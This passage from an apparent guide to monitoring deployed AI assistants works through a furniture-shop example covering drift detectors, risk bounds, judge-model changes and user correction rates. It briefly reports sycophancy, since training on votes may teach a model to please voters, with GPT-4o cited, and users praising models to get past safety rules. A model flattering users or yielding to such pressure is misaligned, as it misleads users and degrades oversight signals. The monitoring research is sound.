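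The early decline also makes the first 20 turns a poor reference period. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy averaged 0.61 over turns 1 to 5 and 0.25 over turns 6 to 20, so the reference average would be 0.34. The detectors in the experiment used 20-turn averages and could not raise an alarm before turn 40. By then every turn in the window came from the stretch where accuracy was about 0.1, so it could hardly fall further. Accuracy collapsed even in the dialogues of constant difficulty, so a threshold set to avoid alarms on them would also miss a collapse.

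The experiment therefore also tested detectors on the dialogues with state summaries, where accuracy fell only when the questions became harder at scheduled turns. A CUSUM on graded accuracy, with rules developed on GPT-4o-mini, detected the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. This detector used the grade of every answer, which the shop's monitor would never have.

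A revised detector, which used the first 30 turns as its reference, caught 14 and 15 of the 18. Its threshold caused no false alarms on GPT-4o-mini but caused three in the 12 stable dialogues with Llama-3 70B. Alarm thresholds seem to transfer between models no better than thresholds for accepting answers.

A single dialogue also contains too little data. If accuracy falls from $p_0$ to $p_1$, a one-sided test on the average of $n$ independent grades can reliably detect the fall only if

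$$p_0 - p_1 \;\geq\; \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate of a single test, $\beta$ is the desired chance of detection and $z$ denotes a quantile of the standard normal distribution. With $p_0 = 0.8$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.8$, the smallest detectable fall is 0.24 for 20 turns of one dialogue and 0.10 for 20 turns of six dialogues together. The shop's 200 weekly grades could reveal a fall of about 0.07. Repeated tests raise all these figures. In simulations with the actual detectors, a single dialogue was enough only for falls of about 0.5.

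The shop should therefore combine conversations and compare the same turn in each period, for example the tenth turn of this month's conversations with the tenth turn of the reference period's. A chart that mixes all turns would also move whenever conversations became longer.

The collapse within 20 turns may not apply to the newest models. Gemma 4 31B was too accurate for the benchmark even at its hardest settings, so the experiment left it out. Accuracy can also drop in shorter conversations. In 48 maths tasks that a user revealed over four to nine turns, GPT-4o-mini solved 69% with its own earlier replies in the transcript and 90% without them. The shop could check for this effect without grades by sending the last question of a long conversation to the model again, with only the customer's messages or a short summary, and counting how often the answer changes. The experiment didn't test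 this check, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

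## Experiments on labels: measuring error with few human grades or a judge model

Confidence and unusualness scores can change while the share of wrong answers stays the same. Operators can instead estimate the loss directly from the few labels they have. A judge model can grade the remaining cases, but operators then have to check the judge too.

### Supervised risk monitoring

A model's risk is its expected loss, which for the furniture shop is the share of wrong answers. In symbols, Podkopaev and Ramdas raise an alarm when

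$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon,$$

where $U_0$ is the upper confidence bound for the reference period, $L_t$ is the lower bound on the average risk since then, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. The lifetime false alarm rate is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities.

Suppose the shop has 2,000 graded outputs from the reference period, 10% of them wrong, and allows each bound an error probability of 2.5%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives a $U_0$ of 13%. With a tolerance of five points, the alarm threshold is 18%. Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses. In one of their simulations with 1,000 reference cases, the bound was about 2.5 points above the estimated risk.

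GLIDE's *Monitors*, a guide to a software library for evaluating AI systems, gives a simple form of the lower bound:

$$L_t = \bar R_t - \frac{u(V_t)}{t}.$$

Here $\bar R_t$ is the average of the first $t$ losses, $V_t$ measures how much they have varied, and $u$ is an allowance for noise that grows with $V_t$. If the assistant gets 30% of answers wrong from the start of monitoring, this bound passes the 18% threshold after about 200 grades, or one week's worth. At a 25% error rate it takes about 510 grades. At 20% it takes about 5,400, or half a year, because the true risk is only two points above the threshold.

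The shop should feed in the grades one at a time. GLIDE's guide describes weekly batches, each reduced to its average, and in that case $t$ counts weeks. Even if the weekly averages didn't vary at all, $u$ would be about 5.4 at an error probability of 2.5%. With a true risk 12 percentage points above the threshold, the alarm would take at least 5.4/0.12, or 45 weeks, however many answers the employees graded each week.

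GLIDE points out that a long quiet period also delays the alarm, because $\bar R_t$ averages over the whole history. After 20 weeks with 10% wrong, it would take more than 13 weeks at 30% to push the shop's average past 18%, even without an allowance for noise. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest restarting the test regularly, as Shin and colleagues do with e-processes. If the shop started a new test every week and wanted at most one false alarm a year, each test would need a false alarm rate of 1/52, or about 2%.

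The tolerance lets the method ignore harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas added fog of three densities to photographs and monitored how often a classifier's prediction sets missed the right label, with a tolerance of five points. Only the densest fog consistently caused an alarm. In a simulation, they showed that a change in the mix of classes can raise or lower a classifier's error rate, depending on which class was more common before. A monitor of the inputs would react the same way in both cases. However, with a five-point tolerance, a lasting rise in the error rate from 10% to 14% never triggers the alarm, so the shop should base the tolerance on how many extra wrong answers it can accept.

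### The prediction-powered estimate

A judge model can grade all the conversations soon after they end, but it may be too strict or too lenient. The prediction-powered estimate uses the employees' grades to correct this bias:

$$\hat R = \bar J_{\text{rest}} + \left(\bar H_{\text{sample}} - \bar J_{\text{sample}}\right),$$

where $\bar J_{\text{rest}}$ is the share of wrong answers according to the judge among the conversations that no employee graded, and the bracket is the average difference between the employees' and the judge's grades on the sample that both graded.

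Suppose the judge finds 18% of the other 9,800 conversations wrong in one week, and the 200 sampled conversations turn out as follows:

| | Judge: wrong | Judge: right |
|---|---|---|
| Employee: wrong | 20 | 4 |
| Employee: right | 12 | 164 |

The employees mark 12% of the sample wrong and the judge marks 16%, so the judge is four percentage points too strict. Subtracting those four points from 18% gives an estimate of 14%. The employees' grades alone would give 12%, which is lower because that week's sample happened to contain slightly easier conversations than the rest.

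Adding a judge that agrees with employees 92% of the time lowers the standard error only from 2.3 points to 2.0. Most answers are right, so agreement is high even if the judge is poor at finding wrong ones. If the judge disagreed with the employees on 30 of the 200 conversations instead of 16, the standard error would be about 2.8 points, and the shop would do better using the employees' grades alone.

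A weight on the judge's grades solves this problem:

$$\hat R = \bar H_{\text{sample}} + \eta\left(\bar J_{\text{rest}} - \bar J_{\text{sample}}\right), \qquad \eta^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(H, J)}{(1 + n/N)\operatorname{Var}(J)},$$

where $n$ is the number of conversations that employees graded and $N$ the number that only the judge graded. With $\eta = 1$ this is the earlier formula, and with $\eta = 0$ the judge has no influence. In the example, the best weight is 0.59, which gives an estimate of 13.2% with a standard error of 1.7 points. The 200 grades are then worth about as much as 360 without a judge.

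The estimate is right on average even if the judge is bad, as long as employees grade a random sample. If they graded only conversations with complaints, the correction would reflect the judge's errors on those conversations, not on the rest. The correction also needs the employees' grades, so using a judge doesn't remove the shop's one-week delay.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimate in the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas. The false alarm guarantee requires no assumption about the judge's quality, but the weight can depend only on earlier data, so the paper estimates it from the previous 60 steps.

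In their language-model experiment, the monitored model was Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model that answered questions from five datasets, including medical and common-sense questions. Each step supplied one question with its true answer and 15 without. After step 200, Zhang and colleagues brought in harder questions, which they had selected because another Qwen model got them wrong. The average risk passed the tolerated level at step 280. The monitor that used only true answers raised its alarm at about step 530. The table shows the average alarm step when another model supplied answers for the other 15 questions:

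| Model that supplied the missing answers | Weight fixed at 1 | Weight adapted to past data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With the best model, the delay after step 280 fell from about 250 steps to 170, and with the worst it fell only to 229. Each step contains one true answer, so the best model saved about 80 grades and the worst about 21. At the shop's rate of grading, that is three days of grading for the best model and less than one day for the worst.

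A weighted estimate can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so the method has to rescale it to fit that range. Rescaling widens the confidence bound, which cancels part of the gain in precision. Zhang and colleagues show that the judge speeds up detection when the reduction in variance outweighs this widening. Most of their experiments also used a high false alarm limit of 25%. A team that wanted 5% would wait longer with either method.

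They found a similar gain on images to which they gradually added noise. The risk passed its limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760 with a second classifier's labels and at about step 800 without them. A variant that used the monitored model's own confidence instead of a second classifier raised the alarm about 30 steps sooner than true labels alone. A monitor that used no labels after deployment raised no alarm in this experiment.

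### Monitoring without any new labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues train a second model to predict the first one's errors. In the shop, this second model would learn from old grades which conversations an employee would probably mark as wrong. After deployment, the monitor tracks the share of cases the second model flags and subtracts the share of false flags found in the reference period.

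Suppose the second model flagged 12% of conversations in the reference period, 8% correctly and 4% wrongly. If it later flags 20%, the monitor counts 16% as real errors, on the assumption that false flags still make up at most 4% of conversations. It raises an alarm if this 16% exceeds the original 8% by more than the tolerance and the allowance for noise.

Instead of labels, the method relies on the assumption that the share of traffic the second model wrongly flags, averaged over the deployment so far, is no higher than in the reference period. A January sale could violate this assumption by bringing in first-time buyers who ask unusual questions that the assistant answers well but the second model flags. The outdated return policy causes the opposite failure, because more answers are wrong while the share of flags stays at 12%.

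Amoukou and colleagues tested the method mainly on tabular data, including house prices, bicycle rentals, credit applications and health records. They created about 7,300 shifts by training models without certain groups of cases and then bringing those groups back. The second models predicted the size of errors poorly, explaining less than 30% of the variation. Even so, the monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, with predicted errors simply substituted for true ones, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

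The monitor did worse on changes that the experimenters hadn't constructed. They trained income classifiers on 2014 US census data from one state and applied them to other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The simpler replacement method detected 1%. The second model therefore looks useful for prioritising human checks, but none of the experiments involved a language model.

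Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, use disagreement instead of predicted errors. Their method, D3M, trains a classifier with many plausible versions of its last layer. For each batch of unlabelled cases, D3M measures how often each version disagrees with the classifier's main prediction and records the highest rate. It does this for many batches from the reference period to establish which rates are normal, then raises an alarm when a new batch's rate is higher than, say, 95% of those reference rates.

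This works if the inputs have changed but the relation between inputs and correct answers hasn't, so D3M can't be relied on to detect an outdated return policy either. Its 5% false alarm rate applies to each batch separately, so weekly tests would need a correction for repeated testing.

With batches of 50 cases, D3M detected 69% of harmful changes on heart disease records, 74% on a newly collected set of test photographs and 99% on tissue slides. Detectron, an older disagreement method, detected 82%, 83% and 96%, but unlike D3M, it needs the training data after deployment. The D3M figures average only the runs in which its false alarm rate stayed within the limit, so they may overstate its performance.

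Nguyen and colleagues' hospital data provide better evidence that the method ignores harmless changes. Their model predicted deaths within 14 days. Patient records changed after 2017, but the model lost little accuracy, and D3M raised few alarms while monitors of the distance between old and new data raised many. When the researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added patients over 85 to the new data, accuracy fell, and D3M detected the change more often as their share grew. However, D3M doesn't yet work for classifiers that consist of a prompt to a language model, so the shop couldn't apply it directly to its assistant.

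### What happens when the judge changes

If an operator charts a judge model's grades without human correction, the chart can move when the supplier updates the judge, even if the assistant hasn't changed. The prediction-powered estimate mostly avoids this problem because each week's correction measures the current judge's bias. But human grades are expensive, and many operators treat the judge's grades as the truth.

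Newer judges aren't reliably better either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared eight judges on four datasets with human labels. Accuracy didn't change significantly in any of the nine comparisons between successive releases of the MiniMax model. On one dataset, the latest release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Taking a majority vote among repeated judgments hardly helped, because the judge tended to repeat its errors. The smallest model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five.

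Li addresses the question of whether the product or the judge has changed. The method sets aside anchor items, a fixed collection of answers that people have already graded, and has the current judge re-score them at regular intervals. For each re-scored anchor $a$, it computes

$$g = \frac{y(a) - h(a) + 1}{2},$$

where $y(a)$ is the judge's score and $h(a)$ the stored human grade, both between 0 and 1. A worse assistant can't affect the average of $g$, because neither the anchors nor their human grades change. Only a change in the judge can. An e-process bets on a rise or fall in the average, and a separate e-process watches the judge's scores on new traffic for a fall in quality.

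If only the traffic monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is that the product changed. If the anchor monitor raises one, the verdict is that the judge changed, unless the traffic alarm came more than a set number of items earlier. This margin, called the guard window, is needed because a changed judge can trigger the traffic monitor before the anchor monitor.

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a set of rated assistant replies, and on TL;DR, a set of rated summaries of online posts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored every item cheaply, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge under observation, scored 30% of them. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and the change came at item 300. In one experiment, Li replaced the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. The table shows in how many of 60 runs the method detected this replacement:

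| Anchors and frequency of re-scoring | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 200 anchors, one re-scored every 5 items | 60 | 50 |
| 150 anchors, one every 8 items | 37 | 23 |
| 50 anchors, one every 20 items | 4 | 4 |

With the largest anchor budget, the median delay was 498 items on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR. The smallest budget allowed only 45 re-scorings between the change and the end of the stream, while the largest allowed 180. Li varied the number of anchors and the frequency of re-scoring together, so the results don't show which matters more.

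The method never reported a product change in these runs, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the traffic monitor detects only falling scores and a more lenient judge raises them. A harsher judge is a better test, so Li also told the original judge to score more strictly. With 200 anchors and a guard window of 300 items, the method correctly reported a judge change in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and in all 120 on TL;DR. The product had also become worse in half of these runs. The method is designed to report such cases as a judge change, so the operator has to check the product again after correcting the judge.

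With too few anchors, the method often gives a wrong verdict instead of no verdict. When Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used 50 anchors with a guard window of 50, the method attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. An operator might then roll back a good update. The traffic monitor can also miss real declines. Even with the full anchor budget and each topic tracked separately, it detected 41 of 60 on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR.

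The rolling z-test raised false alarms on 75% of HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of TL;DR streams. Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, was calibrated on separate streams and had false alarm rates of 8% and 3%, but it detected the lenient judge in only 8% and 40% of runs. On the same anchor scores, the e-process had a false alarm rate of 3% on both datasets.

The shop could detect a change in the judge without the human grades. Because those grades are fixed, any shift in the average of $g$ equals half the shift in the judge's average score on the anchors. The shop could instead store the old judge's scores and compare the new ones with them, item by item. It needs the human grades to decide whether the new judge is better or worse. Those grades can also go out of date. If the return policy changes, the scores from a judge using the new policy will differ from the old grades for good reason.

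### When the average hides the change

Li's monitor tracks the judge's average score, but a new judge can keep nearly the same average and rank the answers differently. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared three pairs of open models that scored the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was on average 0.11 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3, which was compatible with no change, but it was 0.80 stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third.

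The update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 caused a worse failure. The new judge gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone who read a few would probably not have noticed the problem. The same judge separated good work from bad on a set of code reviews, so checking a judge on one kind of task doesn't show that it works on another.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before a new version of the judge goes into use. If more than half the scores have the same value, or the judge barely separates good anchors from flawed ones, the operator should reject the new version. If the ranking changes more than it does when the same judge scores the items twice, the operator should re-score the old items or keep the old judge. If only the overall level of the scores has shifted, correcting the scale is enough. Zhang and Yang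 set these limits after seeing much of their data, so they still need to be tested on other tasks.

A later test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 supported the diagnosis but showed a weakness in small anchor sets. On 48 anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and 12.5% of items crossed the decision threshold. On the larger pool of proposals, it was 0.73 standard deviations stricter, and 33% crossed. Correcting the scale with the anchors reduced that 33% only to 19%. The anchors were a constructed mixture of good, flawed and ordinary proposals. The shop can get more representative anchors by keeping one week's random sample of 200 graded conversations, which requires no extra grading.

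### When a sample of grades beats an indirect signal

Li puts the cost of the full method at about 64% of the cost of running the strong judge on every item, counting model calls but not human grades. At Li's prices, the strong judge costs $0.00156 per item and the cheap one $0.000195, so grading all 10,000 of the shop's weekly conversations with the strong judge would cost $15.60. Even if real conversations cost ten times as much because they are longer, the bill would be $156 a week. The employees' 200 grades take almost 17 hours. At this volume, the shop should reduce human grading time rather than judge calls, whereas a service with ten million conversations a week would have reason to reduce both.

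Whether the human grades are worth their cost depends on the traffic and on how much wrong answers change the indirect signal. Suppose the share of wrong answers rises from 10% to 15%, and the repeat-contact rate is normally 10%. The table compares sampled grades with repeat contacts, using the classical lower bound on CUSUM's delay with one false alarm a year. The figures exclude the week the shop has to wait either way, for the grades or to see whether customers come back.

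| Conversations a week | 200 grades a week | 400 grades a week | Repeat contacts, if half of the extra wrong answers cause one | Repeat contacts, if one in five does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8 weeks | 2.0 weeks | 3.3 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 10,000 | 3.8 weeks | 2.0 weeks | 3 days | 2.4 weeks |
| 100,000 | 3.8 weeks | 2.0 weeks | 8 hours | 2 days |

More traffic speeds up detection from the indirect signal but not from grading, because the precision of a random sample depends on the number of grades and hardly at all on the number of conversations. If one in five extra wrong answers leads to a repeat contact, 200 grades detect a change sooner than the indirect signal when there are fewer than about 6,200 conversations a week. A small service should therefore rely mainly on grades, while a large one can detect many changes sooner from its customers' behaviour. A good judge model raises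 the traffic threshold. If it shortened the delay by a third, as GPT-4.1 did for Zhang and colleagues, 200 grades would detect the change in about 2.6 weeks.

Delay can reverse the comparison. If employees could grade on the same day, the grades would be available a week before the repeat contacts. If correctness depended on a later event, such as a warranty claim months afterward, even a weak indirect signal would be faster.

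More traffic doesn't help detect errors that customers believe, such as an outdated return policy. A judge model given the same outdated help articles would probably approve these answers too, and judges also miss some faults that users notice. Of these signals, only the sampled grades can reveal the outdated policy, if the employees grading the answers know the current one.

When repeat contacts trigger an alarm, the shop could grade an extra random sample of 400 recent conversations to check whether the assistant is the cause. This would take about 33 hours and measure an error rate of 15% to within about 3.5 points, which is enough to distinguish it from the usual 10%.

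## Studies of chat logs: users' corrections in text

The shop has to wait up to a week to learn whether a customer comes back. Some customers object sooner, in their next message, with something like "No, I meant the oak table". The share of messages that contain such an objection is a correction rate, which the shop can compute the same day from text it already stores.

### Building a correction rate

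A customer's first message can't be a reaction to an answer, so only later messages are eligible:

$$C = \frac{\text{eligible messages that correct the previous answer}}{\text{all eligible messages}}.$$

Every customer message after the first is eligible, so a conversation with only one message has none. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) analysed how 372 programmers used a coding assistant at Google in *Reading Between the Lines*. About 83% of the 36,000 messages were eligible, but a third of the 6,300 conversations had no eligible message. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a sample from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and 63% of the sampled conversations had no eligible message.

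The shop also has to decide what counts as a correction. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sort users' reactions into five categories. They labelled 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection in which people try out and compare models, and found 101 reactions in 77 of the conversations. The examples in the table are invented:

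| Label | Example from the shop | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | "How do I return a chair that I've already assembled?", after asking how to return a chair | 37 |
| Point out an error and correct it | "No, I ordered the oak table, not the pine one." | 18 |
| Point out an error without correcting it | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Ask for clarification | "Do the 30 days include weekends?" | 24 |
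| Praise | "Thanks, that worked." | 9 |

The labels are probably easier to apply because they depend on what the user wrote rather than on a guess about how the user felt. A second annotator relabelled part of the sample, and the two annotators' agreement on which messages contained feedback had a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. By contrast, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on a large study with the same title, reports a kappa of 0.13 between the people who labelled interaction quality in that study.

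Requests for clarification are the most ambiguous category. A customer who asks about weekends may have received an incomplete answer or have a new question. The shop should probably count only the first three labels as corrections and chart clarification and praise separately. Users of coding tools can also reject work without writing anything, by interrupting the model or discarding its code.

### How common corrections are

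Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used the same labels but annotated every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. On the conversations that two of them labelled, kappa was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 for the exact label. The table shows how many messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. It omits one LMSYS conversation that the annotators removed because of an error in the older labels.

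| Position of the user's message | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

The LMSYS percentages are too high to represent ordinary traffic, because Liu and colleagues reused conversations already known to contain feedback. They drew the WildChat conversations at random, but sampled only 34.

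Another study of WildChat, *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), found feedback much less often. It used GPT-4 to look for 18 signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 148,715 conversations with more than one user message, and found at least one sign in about 12.8% of them. Liu and colleagues found feedback in 88% of their conversations, counting only the second message. Most of this difference probably comes from how the studies define and detect feedback. Liu and colleagues count a request such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as feedback, because it implies that the first plot was incomplete. A correction rate of 10% therefore means little by itself, and the shop can compare it only with rates that it obtained in exactly the same way.

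### What the detectors get wrong

Nobody at the shop can read 20,000 eligible messages a week, so a language model has to label them. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really contain feedback, and recall is the share of real feedback that the detector flags. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, which flagged 134 passages in their hand-labelled conversations and was right about 58 of them, a precision of 43%. Its recall was 58%. Liu and colleagues wrote a longer prompt with examples for GPT-4o-mini and measured 61% precision and 36% recall on their fully annotated conversations.

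The 61% doesn't show that the detector can distinguish feedback from other messages, because feedback was so common in these conversations that flagging messages at random would have given a precision of at least 63%. The same prompt did better on excerpts of three messages, where it found 69% of the feedback. The test sets were different, but the shop could reasonably try giving the detector one exchange at a time.

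Some errors depend on the kind of chat being rated. In Nam and colleagues' study, the model often mistook pasted error messages for anger, so they had it extract the programmer's own words and rate only those. A model can also mistake a change of subject for a complaint. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who moved on to another function without being dissatisfied. GPT-5.1 misread this as dissatisfaction when it was given the previous answer. The shop should expect the same mistake when a customer moves from delivery dates to cushion covers.

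### Correcting the observed rate

If the shop knows how often its detector errs, it can estimate the true correction rate $\theta$ from the flagged share $p$. It needs the sensitivity $q_1$, which is another name for recall, and the specificity $q_0$, which is the share of other messages that the detector correctly leaves unflagged. Precision won't do, because it changes with the correction rate itself. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

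$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta), \qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Suppose the detector has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, and flags 10.5% of the eligible messages. The corrected rate is

$$\theta = \frac{0.105 + 0.95 - 1}{0.95 + 0.60 - 1} = \frac{0.055}{0.55} = 0.10.$$

Now the shop switches to a new version of the detector, with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 92%. Customers still correct 10% of the answers, but the flagged share rises to 14.7%. With 20,000 eligible messages a week, a CUSUM could raise an alarm within a day. If the shop applies the formula with the old error rates, it estimates that customers correct almost 18% of the answers; with the new error rates, it gets 10% again.

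Changes this large are realistic. Liu and colleagues also ran the older prompt from Don-Yehiya and colleagues on the same conversations, and it had a precision of 76% and a recall of 27%. Given these figures, the new prompt must have flagged about 65% more messages than the old one. The shop should therefore compare the old and new detectors on the same stored messages, as it would for a new judge.

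The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimated error rates. If an employee labels 200 random messages, about 20 will be real user corrections, and a sensitivity estimated from 20 cases has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The corrected rate then has a standard error of about 3.3 points, compared with 2.1 points for an estimate from the employee's labels alone, so the detector adds nothing for a single week. It is more useful for comparing weeks, because an error in the estimated sensitivity affects both weeks similarly.

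When the detector is weak, the formula's estimates are too imprecise to be useful. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a result that the variance grows with the inverse square of the denominator, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$. With a denominator of 0.55, the variance from counting flags is about 3.3 times as large as without the correction, and with a denominator of 0.1 it is 100 times as large. The paper also cites simulations in which prediction-powered estimates were more precise than the formula's, especially with poor judges. The shop could use that method here too, with employees labelling a few messages each week.

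### Longer conversations

The correction rate can also change when conversations get longer or shorter. Suppose every conversation has three customer messages, and one in ten eligible messages is a correction, independently of the others. Then 19% of conversations contain at least one correction. Now the shop's app starts keeping the old chat open when a customer returns, so two visits become one conversation of six messages. The message that opens the second visit becomes eligible, although it asks something new and so isn't a correction. The share of conversations with a correction rises to 34%, and the share of eligible messages that are corrections falls from 10% to 8%, even though the assistant gives the same answers as before.

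The number of corrections per message also rises if customers write more messages in each visit and later messages contain more corrections, as they did in the LMSYS conversations. The shop can avoid this by comparing correction rates at the same turn in each period, as with accuracy in long conversations.

This comparison discards some evidence, though, because bad answers make conversations longer. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants reported on their own conversations with language models and rated 30% of those with follow-up messages as failures, compared with 12% of those without. Failed conversations averaged 6.1 user messages and successful ones 3.1. Nam and colleagues similarly found about ten turns in conversations with negative sentiment and four in neutral ones. The shop should therefore chart conversation length as a separate score.

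### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Votes can be counted without a detector, but few people vote. At Google, programmers voted on 0.6% of the turns and in 2% of the conversations. Nam and colleagues' analysis of the text found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the share with votes. Its labels matched those of two human raters in 75% of the cases they checked, and in 85% of the negative ones.

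Votes were more common in Meta's public research chatbot. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports likes on 4.0% of turns and dislikes on about 3.0% for the larger of two models. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), which covers a later collection of the chatbot's conversations, reports a thumbs up on 2.6% of its messages, a thumbs down on 2.2%, and at least one vote in 19% of conversations. People trying out a research chatbot may be more willing to rate it than people trying to finish their work, so the Google figures are probably a better guide for a support desk.

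Most bad answers receive no vote. Paid raters judged a sample of the chatbot messages without votes and found only 82.5% of them good. Votes can also be wrong. For the smaller BlenderBot 3 model, paid raters agreed with 79% of users' dislikes and 70% of their likes.

Suppose 5% of the shop's customers who get a wrong answer give it a thumbs-down, as do 0.5% of those who get a right answer. If the share of wrong answers rises from 10% to 15%, the thumbs-down rate rises only from 0.95% to 1.18%. With one false alarm a year, CUSUM would take more than five weeks to detect that rise. Detecting it from the employees' 200 weekly grades would take 3.8 weeks, plus the week before the grades arrive.

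The people who vote may also be unusual, and their mix can change. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions, and to conversations where the transcript suggested that they had already adopted a false belief. Sharma and colleagues also point out that as models improve, fewer people may vote because of basic failures, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the votes. The share of thumbs up can therefore change even if the model handles any given request as before. Training on votes may also teach a model to please voters without giving better answers, as with GPT-4o.

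### When praise is a bad sign

Written praise has a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues used an automatic toxicity score to compare 1,000 prompts that had led to praise with 1,000 random prompts from each collection. The prompts that had led to praise were slightly more toxic. When they read the conversations, they found that users often praised a model for not refusing an improper request. In the LMSYS data, many of these users were trying to get around the model's safety rules and used praise to encourage the model.

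The difference in toxicity was small, and in WildChat the prompts that led to praise had the highest average quality, so plenty of praise is sincere. But the shop can't treat more praise as proof of better answers, because customers will also thank the assistant more often if an edit to the system prompt makes it grant refunds outside the return period.

### Customers who don't object

Most failures may leave no trace in what the user writes. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 classify 100,000 WildChat conversations and counted 62,557 failures. Of these, 79% were invisible, meaning the user gave no sign of a problem, 12% were visible, and 9% were mixed. Among conversations with several user messages, half of the failures were invisible. Claude assigned these labels using lists of signals in the conversation, not human grades, so the exact percentages are uncertain. GPT-5.4 agreed with 94%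 of the labels, but two models can make the same mistakes.

Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the WildChat prompts. The models failed much less often. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this is weak evidence about newer models because each conversation had only one user message, so the user had no chance to object.

The users' own reports support the main finding. Saito and colleagues used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them, and tested whether a model could detect their dissatisfaction from the next message they wrote. Average precision over all possible thresholds was 26% for GPT-5.1 and 33% for the best small trained model, compared with 17.8% for random guessing. Some signs of dissatisfaction appeared only when that message was compared with the user's previous one. For example, one user asked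 for an Instagram profile text and then wrote just "SHORTER". An unusualness score that compared the two messages detected such cases better than one that used only the later message.

A correction rate can be useful even if it misses most failures, as long as the share it misses stays constant. Suppose customers object to 21% of the shop's wrong answers, and the detector finds every objection but also flags 5% of the conversations with right answers. If wrong answers rise from 10% to 15%, the share of conversations flagged rises from 6.6% to 7.4%. With 10,000 conversations a week, the lower bound on the delay is 2.6 weeks. That is shorter than the delay with votes or the 200 grades, but this example assumes a better detector than any in the studies.

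### The dispute over noise

Researchers disagree about whether these reactions contain useful information or mostly noise. To test them as training data, Liu and colleagues selected prompts whose answers had received negative feedback. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, once with the feedback and once without it, and trained two small models on them. For Vicuna-7B trained on answers to the WildChat prompts, including the feedback raised the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, from 6.38 to 6.86. It lowered the score on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, from 27.97 to 23.38.

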